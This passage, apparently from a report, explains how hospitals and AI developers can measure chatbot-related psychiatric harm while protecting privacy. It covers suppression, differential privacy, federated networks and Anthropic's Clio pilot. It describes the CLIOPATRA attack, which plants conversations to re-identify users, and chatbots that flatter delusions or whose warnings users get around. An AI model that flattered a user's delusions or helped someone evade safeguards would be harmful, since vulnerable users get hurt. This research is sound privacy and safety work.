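The Danish researchers published the total of 38 patients and the counts for three of the ten categories of harm. Those three account for 11 + 6 + 5 = 22 patients, so the other seven must total 16. If none of the seven is empty, each holds between 1 and 4 patients.

To count the possible tables, first give each category one patient. Nine patients remain, and no category can take more than three of them. The number of ways to share them out is

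$$\binom{15}{6} - 7\binom{11}{6} + 21\binom{7}{6} = 5005 - 3234 + 147 = 1918$$

The first term counts every way of dividing nine patients among seven categories. The second subtracts the divisions that give some category too many patients, and the third adds back those subtracted twice.

But readers also learn from the paper that it lists the categories from most to least common, so they can rule out every table in which a later category is larger than an earlier one. That leaves only 10 of the 1,918 tables.

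This calculation assumes that each patient appears only once and that the researchers did not list an empty category. The first assumption is safe because they labelled patients by their dominant problem. They also had no obvious reason to list an empty category, though "fewer than 5" could include zero. If zeros were possible, there would be 7,140 possible tables before using the order.

Even if only one table were possible, a stranger would learn only how many people in a region of 1.4 million had a particular problem, not who they were. Someone who already knew that a neighbour was among the 38 could learn a little more. The researchers could have prevented this narrowing with almost no effort by listing the seven masked categories alphabetically.

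### Masking a second count to protect the first

Totals often give a masked number away completely. In this invented table, a hospital uses the Danish minimum and masks one count.

| | Delusions | Self-harm | Eating disorders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9 | Masked | 8 | 20 |
| Men | 12 | 6 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 15 | 45 |

A reader can subtract 9 and 8 from 20 to find that three women harmed themselves. Masking the 8 as well would prevent that, but the reader could still get three by subtracting the six men from the total of nine. The hospital therefore has to mask counts in both rows and both columns.

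| | Delusions | Self-harm | Eating disorders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9 | Masked | Masked | 20 |
| Men | 12 | Masked | Masked | 25 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 15 | 45 |

Now the number of women who harmed themselves could be anything from 1 to 8. This method, called complementary or secondary suppression, hides three harmless counts here to protect one. The loss can be much greater. In the Government Analysis Function's example table of benefit claims, statisticians have to mask nine of the twelve counts, which leaves little useful information, according to the guidance.

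Percentages can undo the masking too. ResDAC gives the example of a study that reports 200 white patients with diabetes in one table and shows in another that 4% of them had stage III cancer, which means eight people. The Medicare rule also covers patients whom researchers exclude. If a paper reports that an exclusion reduced a study from 2,000 patients to 1,993, it reveals a group of seven.

Researchers have recovered masked counts from published data. Hungary's statistical office masks counts of 1 and 2 in its data on deaths around birth. *Temporal Trends, Seasonality, and Regional Inequalities in Perinatal Mortality in Hungary, 2000–2023* used the published totals to reconstruct these counts wherever only one answer was possible. The researchers wanted complete figures for studying trends and were not trying to identify families. Where the totals allowed several answers, they filled in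 plausible numbers. They had not recorded which cells were guesses, so they had to test how much their results depended on the guesses.

### Subtracting one release from the next

Tables that are safe to publish separately may not be safe together. For example, the Dayton hospital might publish a running total of patients treated since January 2025 and update it every month.

| | To 28 February 2026 | To 31 March 2026 |
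|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 14 | 15 |
| Self-harm | 6 | 6 |
| Eating disorders | 5 | 5 |

Every number meets the Danish minimum of 5, but subtracting the first column from the second shows that there was one new patient in March, who had delusions. Anyone who knows that Anna went into hospital because of a chatbot that month can infer that she had delusions. If the hospital published each month separately, it would mask the 1 for March, and readers could not recover it by subtraction.

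Slightly different age bands cause the same problem. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) points out that if one table covers ages 0 to 4 and another covers 0 to 5, a reader can work out the figures for five-year-olds. A developer that could choose its own questions might do this by accident, for instance by asking first about patients under 34 and later about patients under 35. The hospital should therefore keep a log of every table it releases and check new requests against it.

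### Rounding

In 2018, NHS Digital replaced manual secondary suppression of its hospital statistics with a method that a computer can apply, because checking every table by hand takes a long time and staff make mistakes. Under that method, the running totals of 14 and 15 in the last example would both appear as 15, so comparing them would not reveal Anna's arrival.

But rounding to the nearest 5 distorts small numbers. A hospital whose cases rose by half, from 8 to 12, would report 10 both times. If cases then rose to 13, it would report a jump from 10 to 15. Rounding also distorts percentages. If 8 out of 27 patients were harmed, the true figure is 30%, but the rounded counts, 10 out of 25, give 40%. NHS Digital's analysts therefore publish a percentage only when the rounded group has at least 400 people.

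### Adding random noise

Statisticians can also change counts at random. The UK Health Security Agency avoids one simple version, which adds 1 to each count, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged. Its *Data management in official statistics policy* (2026) calls such methods more destructive than masking or rounding, and says they may be harder to explain. Differential privacy also adds random noise, but it mathematically guarantees a limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the result.

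The United States standards institute, NIST, published advice on the method by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The 2023 draft from NIST gives the formal definition. Take two datasets, *D₁* and *D₂*, that are identical except that one includes Anna's data and the other does not. A randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

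$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$$

In other words, any published result must be nearly as likely without Anna as with her, and ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna is in the count. After seeing the published number, the reader can be at most 73% sure that she is if ε is 1, and at most 52% sure if ε is 0.1. These limits hold even if the reader knows about all the other patients.

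To achieve this for a count, the hospital adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one patient can change the result, divided by ε. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is √2 times the scale, or about 1.4 when ε is 1 and about 14 when ε is 0.1. The next table shows the range where the published number would fall 95% of the time.

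| True count | With ε = 1 | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 35 to 41 | 8 to 68 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

With ε at 1, the Danish total of 38 would still be useful, but a reader could hardly tell a 3 from a 0. With ε at 0.1, the published figure for a 3 would be negative 37% of the time, and even the 38 would be of little use. NIST reports a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, although many organisations have used values up to 20.

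The noise is the same size whether the true count is 3 or 3,000, so it distorts small counts the most. Epidemiologists worried about this when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (2022) explains that disease rates are calculated by dividing cases by census populations, and that the method changes small populations proportionally more than large ones.

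Hospitals also have to limit how often they answer, because the values of ε add up. If a hospital publishes a running total ten times with ε at 0.1, patients who were in it from the start have the weaker protection of ε = 1. A developer that received ten noisy answers to the same question could average them and cut the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 4.5. The hospital should also count patients rather than notes, because a patient with several notes could change a count of notes by more than 1, which would require more noise.

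The main advantage of differential privacy for evidence about chatbots is that its guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows, even if the recipient is a developer with the chat logs. Masking and rounding offer no such guarantee because both depend on guesses about what readers already know. Differential privacy is most useful for totals from many hospitals, where noise of 3 or 4 patients hardly matters.

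### Anthropic's different standard

Under the Medicare rule, it is a breach if readers can work out a small count. Anthropic does not treat this as a breach in the statistics it publishes about conversations with its chatbot Claude. Its system, Anthropic Insights, has Claude answer set questions about a sample of conversations, then gives outside researchers only descriptions of groups and their sizes. The system drops any group with too few users or conversations, but readers can sometimes work out a missing number.

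Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations. If the published figures say that 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic considers this a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about someone, such as linking a named person to a conversation or revealing something sensitive about a small, recognisable group. (It counts disclosures about organisations too.)

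This position is reasonable for Anthropic's own data. Its pilot studies each used a random sample of about 250,000 conversations, and an outsider can't tell whether a neighbour's conversation is among them. But hospital tables usually cover every patient. Anna's head teacher could be sure that she was in the Dayton table, so he would learn more from a count of 1 than anyone would from Anthropic's one frustrated conversation.

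Anthropic also had privacy researchers at Imperial College London test its published groups. They spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not, though Anthropic had defined what counted as success. They did link one group to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group substantially, so it still relies on minimums in practice.

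Anthropic's standard can also be stricter than a fixed minimum. Anthropic says that narrowing a group to twenty real people matters more if they asked about ending a relationship than if they like swimming. By that reasoning, even a count of 20 patients with psychosis could be too small if a reader could tell who they were. Hospitals are right to ask whether someone could learn something about a patient, but somebody has to judge that separately for each table. A hospital could sensibly apply a fixed minimum by default and make that judgement only when a small number would be an important warning.

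### When the warning is a small number

A new kind of harm nearly always begins with a few cases, so masking small counts hides it when a warning would be most useful. In this invented example, a hospital reports cases each quarter after a developer releases a faulty model.

| Quarter | True count | Danish minimum | English hospital rule | Medicare rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
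| 2 | 1 | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| 3 | 3 | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| 4 | 4 | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | Masked | Masked |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

Under the Danish minimum, eight patients fall ill before the developer sees a number, compared with 15 under the other two rules. Differential privacy wouldn't help much at first, because with ε at 1 the single case in the second quarter could appear as anything from −2 to 4.

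A count that changes from 0 to "masked" gives readers a small warning, but only if the zeros are reliable. *Data quality and disclosure control for hospital-based tooth extraction data*, a set of official English statistics, masks zeros too, because a hospital may have extracted teeth without recording it. Similarly, a hospital may report zero cases of chatbot harm only because nobody asked about it.

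Hiding small counts mainly removes data about small groups and rare problems. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* used death counts from CDC WONDER, a public American database that masks counts below 10. The database masked 14.2% of the 1,190 counts the study needed. The share was 36.8% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 0.6% for people in cities, and nearly all the missing counts were for the three rarest kinds of infection. *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER* notes that many researchers respond by studying only populous regions or whole states. If a chatbot fault mainly affected speakers of a minority language, researchers who did this could easily miss it.

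**Pooling regions** is probably the best remedy. The seven masked Danish categories average 2.3 patients each. Denmark has about 6 million people, a little over four times as many as the region in the study, so if the other regions had similar rates, the national average would be nearly 10 patients per category. Most of the categories would then meet the Danish minimum, though many would still fall short of the Medicare one. Someone has to see the small counts to add them up, unless the hospitals encrypt them first. In the European study of birth anomalies, Denmark let a few named researchers see its small counts and include them in pooled results, as long as they stored them securely and released nothing about fewer than five people. Some places may still have too few cases after pooling. *Selective nonreporting of 5-min Apgar scores*, a study of American births, used eight years of data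 and still could not produce reliable figures for many of the smaller states.

**Longer periods** also raise the counts, and UKHSA suggests adding three years together. That suits a stable disease better than a chatbot, which may go through several versions in that time. Overlapping periods bring back the subtraction problem. If a harm did not exist in 2022, the total for 2023–2025 minus the total for 2022–2024 is the number of cases in 2025.

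**Broader categories** require no waiting. *Nationwide comprehensive epidemiological study of rare diseases in Japan*, which could not publish counts below 10, gives the example of six boys and seven girls with a disease, who could be reported as 13 children. The Danish researchers could have reported their seven rare categories as "other, 16 patients", which would satisfy even the Medicare rule but give a developer very little information. Grouping patients by what the chatbot did would be more useful. A category for patients whose chatbot agreed with false beliefs could include both delusions and mania, and would point engineers toward a particular fault.

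Hospitals can also count something other than patients, such as the days they stay. Few children in England stay on adult psychiatric wards, so NHS Digital publishes the number of days they spent there instead of the number of children. Three children who stay for all of January add 93 days, which is large enough to publish. But a hospital that reports 31 days for January probably had one child there all month, so this method protects the child less than it seems to.

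The researchers masked some of the Danish counts but still named every category of harm. A developer can therefore learn that some patients used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessions, and can test its models for that without knowing how many patients did. Masking does make it harder to judge how serious each problem is. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard, one of the researchers, as urging caution about chatbots for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The count for mania is masked, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence for the warning about bipolar disorder came from the Danish notes.

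## Analysing records where they are held

Adding up cases from many hospitals would make most of the masked Danish counts large enough to publish. Federated analysis lets a coordinator add up these cases without collecting any patient records. The coordinator sends every hospital the same question, and each hospital answers it from its own files and sends back only the answer. Drug regulators have worked like this for over a decade. In 2026 Anthropic tried something similar with chat logs, running outside researchers' questions on conversations that the researchers never saw.

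### How a query travels through Sentinel

The FDA uses the Sentinel network to look for harm from drugs and vaccines after they go on sale. The network's data partners are mostly health insurers, along with some hospital systems. The Sentinel Initiative reports that these partners hold records of 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings and are currently collecting new data on 138.7 million people.

One insurer might store a patient's sex as "F" and another as "2", so each partner first converts its data into a shared format, the Sentinel Common Data Model, as *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* (2024) explains. The coordinators can then write one program that every partner can run. They publish their standard programs, so outsiders can check exactly what a query counts.

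*Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries* describes a query run through Sentinel's pilot version. The operations centre wrote the analysis program, and 15 data partners ran it on their own computers and returned summary results, which the centre combined. Partners normally review their results before sending them, so they can hold back a count that is too small. The study ran under the FDA's public health authority, without ethics board review. A study of a general-purpose chatbot probably couldn't use that authority, because the FDA doesn't regulate most chatbots, but researchers could run one with an ethics board's approval.

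Sentinel can detect very rare harms. Researchers used the pilot system to study about 1.3 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq. They found roughly 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, for every 100,000 infants who received a first dose, and the FDA had the risk added to the vaccine's label in 2013. The researchers had to obtain medical records to confirm the cases because billing codes were not reliable enough, and a chatbot study would probably need to confirm its cases the same way.

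Records in these networks do sometimes leave the organizations that hold them. In the dementia trial described in *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, the insurers Humana and Anthem each ran a central program to find suitable patients, but both were to send deidentified records of individual patients to a university for the final analysis.

Simple totals may also mislead, because people who take a drug may be older or sicker than people who don't. Researchers can adjust for such differences without pooling records, since a linear regression needs only certain sums from each hospital. If $X_k$ is hospital $k$'s table of patient characteristics, with one row per patient, and $y_k$ is its list of outcomes, the coordinator calculates

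$$\hat{\beta} = \Big(\sum_k X_k^{\top} X_k\Big)^{-1} \sum_k X_k^{\top} y_k$$

For linear regression, each hospital sends only the two products $X_k^{\top} X_k$ and $X_k^{\top} y_k$, and the result is the same as if all the patients were in one file. Other kinds of regression need several rounds of messages. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* warns that human error, mismatched software versions and firewalls can stop such an analysis or bias its results. The sums in these products can also reveal individual patients' data. If a hospital has only one chatbot user in the study, the sum of its chatbot users' ages is that patient's age.

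### OHDSI and OpenSAFELY

OHDSI is an international network of researchers who use a different shared format, called OMOP. HERON-UK, a British network that uses OMOP, covers 57 million people through seven data partners, according to OHDSI's *Community Calls*.

In 2020, when doctors were giving the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to people with COVID-19, OHDSI researchers checked its safety in 14 databases from six countries. No country had to hand over its records. Among people who took hydroxychloroquine for rheumatoid arthritis, those who also took the antibiotic azithromycin were about twice as likely to die of heart and circulatory problems within 30 days as those who took hydroxychloroquine with a different antibiotic.

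OpenSAFELY covers about 58 million people registered with general practitioners in England. It runs inside the data centres of the two companies that store most English GP records. Researchers write their programs using made-up data and submit them to run on the real records. They see only tables of results, which trained staff first check for small counts. The system publishes a log of every program that runs, which makes it hard to use the records for anything other than the approved project. In a study of COVID-19 vaccination in children and adolescents, OpenSAFELY researchers found inflammation of the heart or its lining only among the vaccinated, at 27 cases per million after a first dose and 10 per million after a second.

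A chatbot study could copy much of this design. A developer's scientist could write a query without access to any patient's record, and patients could read the query. The design would also simplify the developer's legal position in Europe, because the company would receive only aggregate results.

### Why chatbot harm is harder to find than drug harm

All three networks depend mainly on codes. When a patient collects a drug, the pharmacy's claim records the product, the dose and the date. Anna Keller's insurer would receive a code for psychosis and the dates of her stay in the Dayton hospital, but nothing about the chatbot.

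There seems to be no standard code for chatbot use or for harm from it. The nearest entry in the American list of diagnosis codes is Y93.C2, which means that someone was using a hand-held electronic device when they were injured. The international list, ICD-11, includes gaming disorder, but that covers video games. The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers both had to search doctors' notes for words such as "ChatGPT".

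Most of the networks' data contain no notes to search. Sentinel has historically relied on insurance claims, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes work to add health records, including their free text. The part of Sentinel that has a standard format for notes covers 4.5 million people, according to *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)*. That is about 3% of the number currently adding data to Sentinel. OpenSAFELY's studies don't use free text. OHDSI's format has one table for notes and another for facts that software extracts from them, but a database can join without filling in either.

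A new code would help only if staff asked about chatbots and then remembered to enter it. Hospitals would learn more by asking every psychiatric patient at admission whether they had used a chatbot in the past month, which one, and how often. Staff would record the answers in fixed fields so that a shared program could count them. The answers would also show how many patients used chatbots without apparent harm, the denominator the Danish study lacked.

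### Running one text classifier at every hospital

Until hospitals ask that question, a network would need a classifier, a program that reads notes and flags those that describe possible harm from a chatbot. Each hospital would have to store its notes in a form the program can read and have computers powerful enough to run it. All the hospitals would need to use the same version, since an update at one could look like a rise in cases there. A language model with downloadable weights would suit this well because hospitals could run it without sending notes to an outside company.

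Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms if it were run on every note. One that wrongly flagged one note in 1,000 would raise about 10,700 false alarms on the 10.7 million Danish notes, while the keyword search found only 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. The network should therefore search for a wide range of keywords first and run the classifier only on the matches. In one region, two clinicians can read all the matches, as they did in Denmark. If a hundred such regions took part, there would be about 18,000 notes to read, and a classifier would save a lot of work.

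Each hospital also has to check the classifier against its own notes, because doctors at different hospitals write differently. Suppose the classifier flags 20 patients at each of two hospitals. Local clinicians read the notes and find that 16 of the 20 flags are correct at the first hospital but only 8 at the second. If the classifier catches 80% of true cases at both, the best estimates are 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 cases at the first and 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 at the second. Without the local check, the coordinator would think the two hospitals had the same number of cases.

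The 80% is harder to establish than the number of false alarms, because clinicians have to look for missed cases in the notes that the classifier did not flag, and nearly all of those have nothing to do with chatbots. They could read a sample from patients with a first episode of psychosis, where missed cases are more likely, but they would still miss any patient whom nobody had asked about chatbots. A Danish hospital would also need its own test, since a classifier that works in English may do worse on Danish notes.

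### Adding counts without revealing them

After the local check, some hospitals may have only two or three cases, which their rules forbid them to report. With secure aggregation, the coordinator can learn the total without seeing any hospital's count.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 3, 2 and 4 cases. Each pair privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 999. One hospital adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. Results wrap around to stay between 0 and 999, so 1,282 becomes 282 and −120 becomes 880.

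| Hospital | True count | Number shared with A | Number shared with B | Number shared with C | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | +417 | +862 | 282 |
| B | 2 | −417 | – | +295 | 880 |
| C | 4 | −862 | −295 | – | 847 |

The coordinator adds 282, 880 and 847 to get 2,009, which becomes 9 on the dial. Each random number was added once and subtracted once, so the random numbers cancel out and leave the true total. Someone who sees only the 282 from hospital A learns nothing about its count, because every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely to produce it.

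The total still reveals something about the individual counts. Hospital A, which has 3 cases, can work out that the other two have 6 between them. If A and B compared their counts, they would know that C has 4. The coordinator could also find C's count by running the same query twice, once with C and once without. A network should therefore require a minimum number of hospitals in every query and keep the same ones when a query is repeated. The usual minimum counts also apply to the total, and 9 would meet the Danish minimum but not Medicare's.

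If C's computer fails after the hospitals have agreed on their random numbers, the other two messages add up to a meaningless 162 on the dial. Practical versions of the method let the remaining hospitals recover the missing numbers. Mistakes are harder to deal with. If C types 40 instead of 4, the coordinator gets a total of 45 and can't tell which hospital to call.

The coordinator also cannot see whether two hospitals have counted the same patient. Sentinel similarly counts 405.0 million patients who have had drug and medical coverage, more than the population of the United States, partly because people who change insurer may get a second identifier. If Anna went to one hospital's emergency department and was then an inpatient at another, she could be counted as two of the nine cases.

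### Training a model across hospitals

Hospitals can also train a shared model without pooling their notes, for example to recognise early signs of chatbot harm. The coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital adjusts the copy using its own patients and returns the new weights, the numbers that determine what the model predicts. The coordinator then averages them, giving larger hospitals more influence:

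$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ stands for the weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of patients it used, and $n$ is the total number of patients. The coordinator sends the averaged model to the hospitals, which repeat the process, often many times.

Patient records stay in the hospital, but the changes in the model's weights can reveal what a record contains. Suppose a simple model (a logistic regression) uses a patient's age and months of heavy chatbot use to predict whether a doctor will find that the chatbot did harm. The model gives Anna a 60% chance, and her doctor finds harm, so the model's error is 0.4. In one training step, the weight for each item, such as age, changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the patient's value for that item. The model also has a constant term, for which every patient has the value 1.

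| Item | Anna's value | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.4 |
| Age | 34 | 13.6 |
| Months of heavy use | 4 | 1.6 |

If the hospital trained on Anna alone, the coordinator could divide 13.6 by 0.4 to get her age and 1.6 by 0.4 to get the four months. If each step used a hundred patients, their values would be mixed together and much harder to separate. Updates from larger models reveal training data in more complicated ways, but since 2019 researchers have reconstructed images and short texts from the updates of models trained on a few examples at a time.

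Federated learning is poorly suited to rare harms. A hospital with two cases can contribute little to the model, and its update mostly reflects those two patients. Secure aggregation would help protect them by showing the coordinator only the sum of the hospitals' updates, and hospitals could also add random noise. Even so, the finished model might repeat phrases from the notes it was trained on.

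Hospitals can probably answer most questions about chatbots without training a model. Current language models can apply a written definition to records, so the coordinator can send every hospital the same instructions and invented examples. The hospitals then return counts, which are much easier to protect than model weights.

### How Anthropic answers questions about its chat logs

A developer has all its logs in one place, so it doesn't need a network to analyse them. But outsiders can't read the logs, and may not trust an analysis they had no say in. Anthropic addresses this with Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio.

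A researcher writes questions, which Anthropic calls facets, and Claude answers each one for every conversation in a sample. Some questions have a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the chatbot disagreed with the user, and the system tallies those. Others are open, such as what the user wanted. The system turns each open answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then groups the answers using a standard method called k-means. This method picks a central point for each group, assigns every answer to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

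The system then drops groups that come from too few conversations or accounts. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, with instructions to leave out private information. In the original design, a final check removes any description that still contains private information. If Anna had used Claude, her conversations might be grouped with those of other people who believe they have a special mission, and the researcher should never learn about the water supply.

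Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 real conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic's safety staff use the system with fewer protections. They keep the small groups, skip the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. They used this version to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. Anthropic could also use it to investigate a hospital's report, but outside researchers get only the protected version.

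### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three research groups: a laboratory at Stanford that studies language technology, one at Oxford that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied the programming tool Claude Code.

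The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions. The company then ran them on its own data, and staff read every description before passing the results on. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a draft.

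The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise, the groups could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked the groups to correct some descriptions of its method. The contract terms are good for a first attempt, but Anthropic chose the partners from groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and had the final say over which results to share. A company could also interpret "confidential information" to cover a great deal.

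Anthropic redacted or removed 1.8% of the groups in METR's open-ended results, 1.9% in Stanford's and 3.33% in Oxford's. These groups contained 2.96% to 4.28% of each study's conversations. Anthropic also withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading answers. Stanford's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026), says that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, but Anthropic says that it shared most results about misuse and withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards.

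That exception could matter a lot for a study of chatbot harm. The San Francisco patient who thought she was in contact with a dead relative found a newer model harder to manipulate, which suggests that she had been getting around the older model's warnings. Researchers would want to know how distressed users get around such warnings, and Anthropic might withhold that information.

None of the three groups studied psychosis or suicide. Stanford's results are mainly about work. For example, 49.7% of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. Oxford's study is more relevant to harm. In its early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). If people resist being contradicted,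 a developer has a commercial reason to make its chatbot agreeable. But the results don't show whether the user's mood or the chatbot's behaviour came first.

Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new model, so METR could compare conversations from before and after the release. Researchers could make the same comparison to check whether a new version agrees with fewer delusional beliefs.

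### What Claude's labels can and can't show

Researchers can't read the conversations behind the results, so they depend on Claude's answers being right. The Stanford group tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until agreement on those ten reached 100%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because they tested the final instructions on the same conversations they had used to improve them. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

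Rehearsing on public data also has limits. WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's normal traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading answers on the real conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review.

The labels also tend to exaggerate problems. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something, even when nothing did. Its instructions encourage it to name harmful behaviour clearly, and its own habits can add to the exaggeration. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that agrees with a user, which Claude may label "uncritical sycophancy". A study of chatbots and delusions could therefore easily count a chatbot's agreement with a sensible remark as harmful.

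Anthropic advises researchers to offer "nothing notable" as an answer, or to first use a separate classifier to pick out worrying conversations. It strongly recommends against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. The original tests measured accuracy on questions about a conversation's topic. They did not cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour, and clinicians would have to test these before anyone relied on the answers.

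Rare harms may not show up at all. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If Claude's conversations had such signs at the same rate, a sample of 250,000 would include about 25, and a minimum of 50 conversations per group would exclude them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not useful for finding rare patterns. A developer could address this by first filtering a much larger sample. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about politics and then grouped only those. At a rate of 0.01%, Anthropic would have to search 25 million conversations to find 2,500 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

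A larger sample still wouldn't show how anyone's illness developed. The system treats each conversation separately, and each study in the pilot drew a new random sample. Anna wrote to her chatbot for four months, but a sample might include one of her conversations from January and nothing from March. A researcher could see that a chatbot had agreed with a strange belief, but not whether the user slept less the following week or ended up in hospital. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy rules if it supported studies that follow users over time.

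### Could someone still identify a user?

Privacy researchers at Imperial College London, with $1,000 of Claude credit, failed to identify any users. Anthropic modelled the attacker on the British "motivated intruder", with access to the best AI models but only to information that a member of the public could reasonably get. The test did not cover a hospital that knows when a patient fell ill and what she believed.

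Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, argue that the test was too easy in another way. They built a copy of the system, filled it with public conversations, and added 100 artificial medical conversations as targets. Their attacker could plant conversations in the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. When the system ran on Claude models and the attacker guessed only when confident, it named the disease of 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. A language model guessing from the same three facts was right about a quarter of the time.

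The attack became much less effective as the data grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, but on only 2% among 100,000. Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged them impractical, because it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that some people already send chatbots huge numbers of automated messages.

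Anthropic is probably right that the risk was small in the pilot, because an attacker had little chance of getting one particular person's conversation into the sample. A study of psychosis would be riskier because it would keep only the few thousand relevant conversations, making the dataset smaller and a known patient more likely to be in it. *CLIOPATRA* calls for a mathematical guarantee instead of layers of checks. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar system that offers one through differential privacy. To do so, it relies on keywords for its summaries, and these may not distinguish a chatbot that encouraged a delusion from one that questioned it.

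### Evidence from users instead of companies

Anthropic's pilot let outsiders choose the questions, but Anthropic chose which products and users to include. The pilot left out business customers, and its Claude Code sample included only people who had agreed to let the company train on their data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage figures, likewise covers only accounts that individuals manage. Neither company's figures include people who use another developer's companion app.

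The AI Observatory, a project led by researchers from Stanford and MIT, set out partly to correct this. Anka Reuel, one of its leaders, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what the companies publish. The researchers argue that companies release only the data they want people to see, and that their reports tend to miss differences between models and even within one model. The project combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share, totalling 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people and 52 models.

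Researchers can read these conversations themselves, so they don't have to rely on unreliable labels. But there are too few conversations to study rare harms. If 0.07% of the 5,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT users in a given week, that would be three or four people. The conversations also date from 2023 to 2025, so they are of little use for studying the newest models.

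Rutgers University now has a much larger collection. For its *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations for twelve months, up to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults. At OpenAI's rate, about 46 of those adults would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and researchers could follow how their conversations changed over the year. They could also ask the participants what happened to them, which nobody can do with anonymous conversations. But people who are becoming paranoid may stay out of such a panel, just as they may opt out of the European Health Data Space.

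## Matching hospital records to chat logs

Someone with both Anna Keller's chat log and her record from the Dayton hospital could put them on one timeline, which might look like this.

| When | Chat log | Hospital record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A few messages a day, mostly about lesson plans | Nothing |
| December 2025 | 40 messages a day; the chatbot calls her ideas about the water supply brilliant | Nothing |
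| Late January 2026 | A new model version; 300 messages a day, many of them at 4 a.m. | Her sister later tells a doctor that Anna stopped sleeping "around the end of January" |
| 14 March 2026 | Last message | Admission with psychosis |

The hospital record contains the diagnosis, and the chat log contains the model version and the chatbot's words. Both are needed to show that Anna's chatbot use had grown well before she stopped sleeping, then surged around that time.

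The order of events matters because psychiatrists don't know how chatbots and psychosis are connected. Karthik Sarma, the San Francisco psychiatrist, describes three possibilities in the article by López González, and each of them predicts a somewhat different timeline:

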